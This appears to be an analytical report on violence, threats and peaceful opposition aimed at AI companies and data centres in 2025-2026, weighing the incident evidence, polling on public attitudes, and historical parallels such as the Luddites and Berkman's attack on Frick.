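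The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as "punishment" for a supposed theft. His motive could have been anger about how AI companies obtain their data or a personal grudge. Ellis and colleagues also found records of San Francisco police responding to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that such threats were increasing.

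Large companies have always attracted people with private grievances or serious mental illness, so threats like these against a famous company's employees are easy to mistake for part of a movement against AI. Ellis and colleagues had good reason to include both incidents in a report on executives' fears, since the people threatened must take them seriously whatever the motive. Counting the incidents as anti-AI violence requires more evidence.

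### Sabotage in Europe

In Europe, attackers have mostly targeted infrastructure. In November 2025 anarchists set fire to a building site in Meudon, near Paris, where the company Equinix was adding AI training facilities to a data centre. They accused Equinix of helping to develop AI for surveillance and for weapons used in Gaza. In January 2026 an anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin by attacking cables. According to Lubrano, the group described the attack as resistance to the fossil fuel industry and to AI's demand for electricity.

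The disruption in Berlin was far larger than any in the American cases. But the Vulkangruppe has been active since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks on technology and infrastructure, including one in 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's German factory for several days. AI seems to have given its members a new reason for such attacks, but they would probably have attacked something in 2026 even if ChatGPT had never existed.

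Two incidents in the Netherlands were closer to ordinary protest. In July, members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre to protest its electricity use and the power of a few very rich people, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). Later, police arrested hundreds of people at a protest over a Microsoft data centre and seized break-in tools, according to *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* (Tom's Hardware). Most people at a protest of that size may have done nothing violent, so the number of arrests does not reliably indicate how many people were violent.

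In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that intruders had left graffiti calling on people to "Burn the Data Centers". Wilkins linked the attack to fear of an AI doomsday, though the slogan itself shows only hostility to data centres, not the reason for it.

### The White House plot

In June the authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior government officials at UFC Freedom 250, a martial arts event at the White House. The Soufan Center listed concern about data centres' water use among several grievances behind the plot. If it had succeeded, it would have been by far the most serious case in the table.

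It is also one of the weakest examples of anti-AI violence. The alleged targets were politicians, and someone with several reasons to hate the government might have joined the plot without any view on data centres. The case qualifies for inclusion only because the rule covers any case in which opposition to AI was a motive, even if it wasn't the main one.

### Official warnings

American "fusion centres", which share intelligence among local, state and federal agencies, were warning about attacks on data centres before the firebombing. In December 2025 one of them, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, which is part of the Philadelphia police, wrote in a bulletin that violent extremists were "likely interested" in targeting data centres. Sledge and Biddle obtained the bulletin and reported in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) that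 it contained little evidence of concrete threats. The centre acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area.

The bulletin's examples included an online comment about wanting to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to *Dune*. Moreno-Gama took his username from the *Dune* novels, but such references are too common to have led the police to him. The bulletin also treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objected that opponents of data centres were raising "legitimate, popular political concerns".

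Wired later obtained further documents on what federal agencies call "anti-tech extremism". SOFX's summary, *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*, reported a Northern Virginia centre's warning that anti-government extremists "have conducted pre-operational planning" against data centres and other infrastructure. According to Computing's summary, *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, the centre warned only that they "may" do so. Planning that had already happened would be much more serious, but neither summary describes an arrest or a specific plot to support that claim.

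A Western Pennsylvania centre's broad list of possible attackers included foreign states, criminal groups and environmental extremists. The list may help data centre owners plan security, but it is not evidence that opponents of AI are becoming violent.

The FBI contacted data centre operators more often about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026). Experts told a House subcommittee that the federal government had not done enough to recognise how damaging an attack could be.

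### What companies and officials changed

Little public information exists about how much opposition to AI has added to security costs. The best-known figures, such as Meta's spending on Mark Zuckerberg's protection, predate the firebombing and cover threats of every kind. Reported precautions include OpenAI telling staff to hide their connection to the company during the 2025 alert and Effingham County adding security at public meetings.

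Krištopaitytė (2026) reports that Anthropic is monitoring its critics in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. *Allegations of Anthropic Building Predictive Surveillance Spark Debate Over Executive Security*, from the news aggregator 0dev, instead describes ordinary security measures that followed a direct threat, in which a user reportedly told Claude about having a rifle aimed at Amodei. The aggregator is a weak source, but the two descriptions can both be true, because a company that searches the internet for threats will inevitably read posts by peaceful critics. The important questions are what information the company keeps and with whom it shares it.

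Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) recommended better protection for people and infrastructure but warned against treating critics of technology as a security problem. Arrests at public meetings show how easily that can happen. Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (2026) describes mostly peaceful opponents of data centres, including an Oklahoma farmer who spoke a few seconds past the time limit.

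### Was there a wave?

There is only weak evidence that attacks became more frequent or that they were connected, both of which the word "wave" implies. Threats, however, do seem to have increased.

Thirteen of the 16 cases in the table have an established or alleged link to AI. They span the 13 months from November 2025 to November 2026, an average of one a month. Three happened in April, but this is weak evidence that cases were becoming more frequent. If cases occurred independently at a constant rate of one a month, there would be about a 66% chance of at least one month with three or more. The number of cases also did not rise afterwards, with eight in the six months up to the end of April and five in the seven months that followed.

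These figures cover only cases that journalists or researchers noticed, and many threats never become public. An increase is still possible, but the figures show that April's cluster is poor evidence of one.

More news coverage makes it harder to judge any increase in attacks and threats. The Soufan Center tracked posts about data centres from July 2025 to July 2026 and found a surge beginning in April. After that, each new incident spread much further online than it would have earlier in the year. A threat against a township official that only a local newspaper would have covered in February could become national news in June. The researchers found hundreds of posts with threatening language, but these were a small fraction of all opposition to data centres. Most of the direct threats targeted infrastructure, and many of the vaguer ones named no place or person.

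The attackers' motives had little in common. Moreno-Gama allegedly feared extinction, the French anarchists objected to surveillance and war, and the Indianapolis shooter opposed data centres for unknown reasons. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* similarly states that the two April attacks "do not establish a unified movement". Lubrano also rejects the idea of a coordinated campaign, but thinks that people with different beliefs are converging on similar targets. The cases fit that description, and the lack of coordination could make the danger harder to manage, since no single organisation could call the attackers off.

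There is some evidence that Moreno-Gama was imitating Mangione, whom he named and whose alleged crime had nothing to do with AI. None of the later attackers or suspects in the table is known to have cited Moreno-Gama as an example. Lubrano noted that some people online praised the attack on Altman's home, one of them suggesting that it "should be a nightly occurrence". The Soufan Center found much less online support for Moreno-Gama than Mangione had received.

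There may be a wider pool of potential attackers. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites research that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, though this does not show that the fear causes the support.

The 2025 attacks on Tesla are a useful comparison because they did form a wave. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had a prominent role in the Trump administration. Between late January and late March, attackers threw Molotov cocktails at a Tesla store in Salem, Oregon, and someone later shot at it. Others burned charging stations near Boston and fired at a second Oregon store, and police found incendiary devices in a showroom in Austin, Texas. In Europe, anarchists circulated a call to "Burn a Tesla", and attacks followed on dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome,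 Berlin and Dresden. These attacks count as a wave because they targeted one company, involved similar methods and came close together, even though American investigators found no evidence of central coordination.

The AI cases came more slowly than the attacks on Tesla and were more scattered and varied. Eight of the 13 involved an attack, plot or threat against individuals, whereas Tesla's attackers mostly damaged cars, chargers and shops.

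Lubrano may still be right that anti-technology violence has been quietly escalating for years, but he acknowledges that nobody has a comprehensive database of attacks. Older cases are often classified as anarchist or environmentalist, and some campaigns have faded. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, an extremist network that killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011, claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined. According to Europol figures that Lubrano cites, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. This category includes much of the European sabotage, but its share did not rise steadily, and the figures do not separate attacks on AI from the rest.

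## Public opposition to AI and its relation to the violence

Peaceful opposition to AI was far more common than violence in 2026, and it was already growing before the attack on Altman's home. Residents opposed data centres at planning meetings, voters removed councillors, and developers cancelled or postponed dozens of projects. Several commentators in April treated the firebombing as an extreme form of this opposition. They may have been partly right, but most people's complaints about AI differed from the fear that allegedly motivated Moreno-Gama.

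### What Americans told pollsters

Americans' general unease about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has barely changed since. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew has asked the question since 2021, with slightly different wording the first time.

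| Survey | More concerned than excited, all adults | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% |

Concern about AI jumped most in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last two surveys were taken before and after the attack on Altman's home, and the difference between them for all adults is too small to mean much. Among young adults, however, concern has risen 16 points in two years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 73% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

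Polls differ on how hostile young people are to AI. YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) surveyed 1,120 adult citizens ten days after the attack and found that 45% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 32% a positive one. Only 277 respondents were under 30, and they were slightly more positive than negative. By October, 65% of Americans under 30 and 57% of all adults said AI was bad for society, according to a poll described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). YouGov offered a neutral answer, which may explain some of the difference between the polls.

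In the October poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure for any danger ABC News reported, but that share represents nearly 90 million adults who hold the belief behind the firebombing.

### The fight over data centres

Opposition to local data centres rose. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares University of Pennsylvania surveys from before and after the attack. In February and March, 49% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Between 16 June and 19 July, 61% of a sample of 1,320 did, with majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Heavy users of AI were about as opposed as people who never used it.

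Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* gives a much higher figure, 71%, for 2–18 March. Gallup asked specifically about data centres for AI, while Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, as a quarter did in the summer. Only repeated questions from the same pollster can show a trend, so the 57% in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published in November, doesn't show that opposition has fallen. Parks (2026), in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, reported another rise in opposition across party lines between January and July.

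Opponents mostly give practical reasons. Half of the opponents Gallup questioned mentioned the resources data centres use, especially water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned the quality of local life. Concern about AI itself accounted for a small part of the opposition. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), worried that the cost of improving infrastructure would fall on "the people, the consumers of the utility".

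*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that support for statewide bans on data centres softened if companies promised to cover the related electricity costs and reduce the environmental damage. Few people say they know a lot about data centres, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, so their views could change as they learn more.

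#### Projects blocked and delayed

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The 2025 total was $156 billion (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter*, 2026). Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI firm 10a Labs, also counted 833 opposition groups in 49 states, about twice as many as before (The Next Web, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, 2026).

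The dollar figures overstate the opposition's success because they count delayed projects the same as cancelled ones. A count of cancellations alone is much smaller. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Heatmap Pro, a research service, found 25 projects cancelled after local resistance in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. Both measures grew rapidly, and Data Center Watch's record quarter ended ten days before the firebombing.

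#### Saline Township

Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan with just over 2,000 people, shows why residents can feel they have no say. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a huge data centre. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board had little money for a long court case and settled in October. The settlement let the project go ahead but limited its water use and noise, and provided about $14 million for local fire services, farmland preservation and other community purposes.

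OpenAI and Oracle then emerged as the intended users. In December Michigan's utility regulator approved the electricity contracts without the full hearing that opponents wanted. The residents had lost the dispute within weeks of winning the vote. The township board had tried to stop the project but could not afford to keep fighting. Even so, the township treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in May 2026 over threats.

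#### Elections and moratoria

Elsewhere opponents had more success. A town of 12,000 people near St Louis voted out all the incumbents on its council in April after they approved a data centre, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Most bans and pauses have come from counties and municipalities, but fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions too. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

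On 14 July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts new projects needing more than 50 megawatts of electricity while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. The pause can last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Texas has also paused permits for large data centres, Annenberg reported.

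Rasmussen Reports claimed that opposition to data centres had "a huge impact" on November's midterm elections. A poll showing that voters dislike data centres does not establish this, since they may have based their votes on other issues.

### How people reacted to the attack

Politicians, executives and AI's best-known critics condemned the firebombing, but the response in social media comments was very different. Roytburg reported that comments on Instagram and TikTok "generally run in one direction", and quoted "He's not scared enough" and "FREE THAT MAN HE DID NOTHING WRONG." jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* described a similar contrast between Instagram and the AI safety world. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reported that many TikTok commentators played down or justified the violence. Some compared those involved to Luigi Mangione.

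Roytburg presented the reaction as a generational divide, but she compared professional commentators with anonymous commenters, who differ in much more than age. A teenager who cheers a firebombing under a nickname might get a few hundred likes, without the risk of losing their job that a columnist would face.

Comments like these are poor evidence of how many people approve. Very few people who see a post comment on it, and those who find an attack horrifying often have nothing to add. Platforms tend to promote comments that get a strong response. Some comments are jokes, and others come from people who post the same thing everywhere. If a million people watched a video and 2,000 left approving comments, the comments would look overwhelming but represent 0.2% of the audience. Actual approval could be higher, because some people who approve would never write it down. The Soufan Center searched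 more systematically and called the volume of support "limited but notable".

No national pollster appears to have asked about the attack on Altman. The closest available survey is YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), which polled 1,115 adult citizens from 27 to 30 April. It found that 13% thought violence could sometimes be justified to hold the government or politicians accountable, 65% thought it never could, and most of the rest were unsure. Only 4% called it appropriate to threaten political opponents with violence.

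Neither question is about technology executives, and approval of violence against an unpopular billionaire could be higher. The timing also matters because a gunman had opened fire outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner on 25 April, and an expert told PolitiFact that recent news can affect how people understand even a general question about violence. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that the comment sections reflected national opinion.

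### The Luddites and the Industrial Revolution

Lubrano compared the backlash to the Luddites, and Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it resembled the Second Industrial Revolution of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Tomic thought the attacker was most likely "a disturbed individual", but he saw rapid technological change, widespread anxiety and institutions that could not keep up in both periods.

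The Luddites broke textile machines, mainly between 1811 and 1813, in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Knitters in Nottinghamshire had used stocking frames for generations and did not object to the machine itself. They broke the frames of employers who used wide frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or cut pay, and often left other employers' frames alone. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, destroyed shearing frames that could replace them.

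The Luddites had few lawful ways to object. Most could not vote, Parliament had banned trade unions, and in 1809 it repealed old laws that protected the woollen trades. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", because workers used it to pressure employers when they could not legally strike. The government sent thousands of soldiers in response and made frame-breaking punishable by death.

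This history fits the wider backlash fairly well. Many Americans expect AI to take people's jobs. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a Stanford report in which 73% of experts, but only 23% of the public, were positive about AI's long-term effect on jobs. Like the Nottinghamshire knitters, opponents of data centres object to the terms on which a technology is introduced, and some would accept it on better terms. The comparison is weaker on political rights, because residents of Saline Township could vote, sue and speak at meetings, even though none of this stopped the project.

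The Luddite comparison does not fit Moreno-Gama. The Luddites acted in groups, with help from neighbours who shared their grievance, and mostly attacked property. They wanted things an employer could grant, such as better pay. Moreno-Gama allegedly acted alone and tried to kill a man he had never worked for, because he expected AI to end humanity, a fear no wage agreement or compensation scheme would have addressed. Lubrano objected in Dawn to calling such attackers lone wolves, since they belong to a "digital ecosystem", but reading the same websites as other people is very different from planning a raid with them. The closest Luddite parallel is the murder of William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner, in April 1812, but several local men carried out that ambush.

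A better match from Tomic's period is Alexander Berkman's attack on Henry Clay Frick, who was running the Carnegie steel company during a bitter strike at its Homestead works. In July 1892 Berkman, a 21-year-old anarchist who had never worked at Homestead, travelled to Pittsburgh and shot Frick. He hoped that killing Frick would inspire workers to revolt, much as Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he wanted to "lead by example". Frick survived, and the strikers disowned the attack.

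### Does discontent make violence likelier?

The timing of the known cases gives little support to the simplest version of the claim, that attacks on a technology increase as more people dislike it. General concern about AI jumped in 2023, but the attacks and threats listed in the previous section began in late 2025, when concern had been flat for two years. Opposition to local data centres then rose 12 points between spring and summer 2026, while the number of known cases fell slightly. An effect is still plausible, because a larger group of angry people should contain more who are willing to use violence, and 13 cases are too few to rule it out.

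Research on earlier unrest also gives reason for doubt. David Snyder and Charles Tilly compared economic hardship with collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and found that hardship did not predict the violence. Political struggles and government repression were better predictors. They studied riots and uprisings, so their result may not apply to people who act alone.

A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. Shannon Hiller of Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative, in a news report reposted by Spiegelstuff (2026), said that the growing dispute over AI and data centres did not by itself mean more violence. But she saw "an uptick in cases of harassment and threats", even at the local level, and linked it to the general hostility of American politics and the speed of decisions. Unlike a general dislike of chatbots, a planning dispute gives angry people a date, a place and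 the name of an official. The previous section's table includes five American cases that arose from local data centre disputes. Four were in the Midwest, where Gallup found the highest opposition, at 76%, but this could be a coincidence, since opposition in the South was 75%.

Discontent about electricity bills and water use explains much less about the firebombing, since Moreno-Gama was concerned about human extinction and joined PauseAI's server before most of the disputes over data centres. Nobody has published evidence that wider public discontent encouraged him.

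### Did the attack help or hurt the peaceful movement?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank can help moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole cause look dangerous. Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate Black organisations in the American civil rights movement increased as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s.

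Experiments have found a similar benefit. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two studies with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one, because the moderates seemed less extreme by contrast. Radical tactics, such as destroying property or using violence, produced the effect, but radical aims did not.

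Evidence from real campaigns is less encouraging. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that an armed movement alongside a mass nonviolent campaign did not reliably help or hurt the campaign's chances of success between 1900 and 2006, but tended to reduce participation. Omar Wasow found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent protests pushed white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided the 1968 presidential election.

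These findings can all be true, because people can like a moderate group more without joining it or voting for its policies. They also concern organised groups or large protests, and a man acting alone, disowned by every organisation, may affect a movement's image differently. Berkman's attack is again the closer case, and it seems to have harmed the Homestead strike. Hugh O'Donnell, a leader of the strikers, said the bullet had gone "straight through the heart of the Homestead strike". He may have exaggerated, since state troops had already arrived to protect the works and the strike was in trouble.

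The 2026 polls show no clear effect of the attack on public opinion. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of adults expecting AI to harm the country was 42% before the attack and 39% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds. Both figures should have fallen noticeably if the firebombing had discredited criticism of AI in general. However, a brief effect could have faded by the second survey in mid-June, and Annenberg did not ask about PauseAI or Stop AI, whose reputations were more at risk than those of the residents fighting data centres.

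The attack on Altman probably did not cause the rise in opposition to data centres, because it had nothing to do with them and general views of AI stayed the same. The shooting at Ron Gibson's home is a more plausible influence, since it put a data centre dispute in the national news. The protests, rising electricity bills and new building plans of those months did the same. The surveys cannot separate these influences, but they do show that opposition grew despite the widely reported shooting.

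New York's pause came three months after the attack, but legislators in several states had been working on restrictions since before April, and the official reasons for the pause were environmental. The pause did little to address fears of extinction, because companies can still build and train their models elsewhere. In September, President Trump met leading AI executives and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, ABC News reported. This was far short of the binding international treaty that PauseAI wants. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI, who condemned the firebombing, told Dawn in April that she hoped it would be an "icebreaking moment" that made everyone listen to the public.
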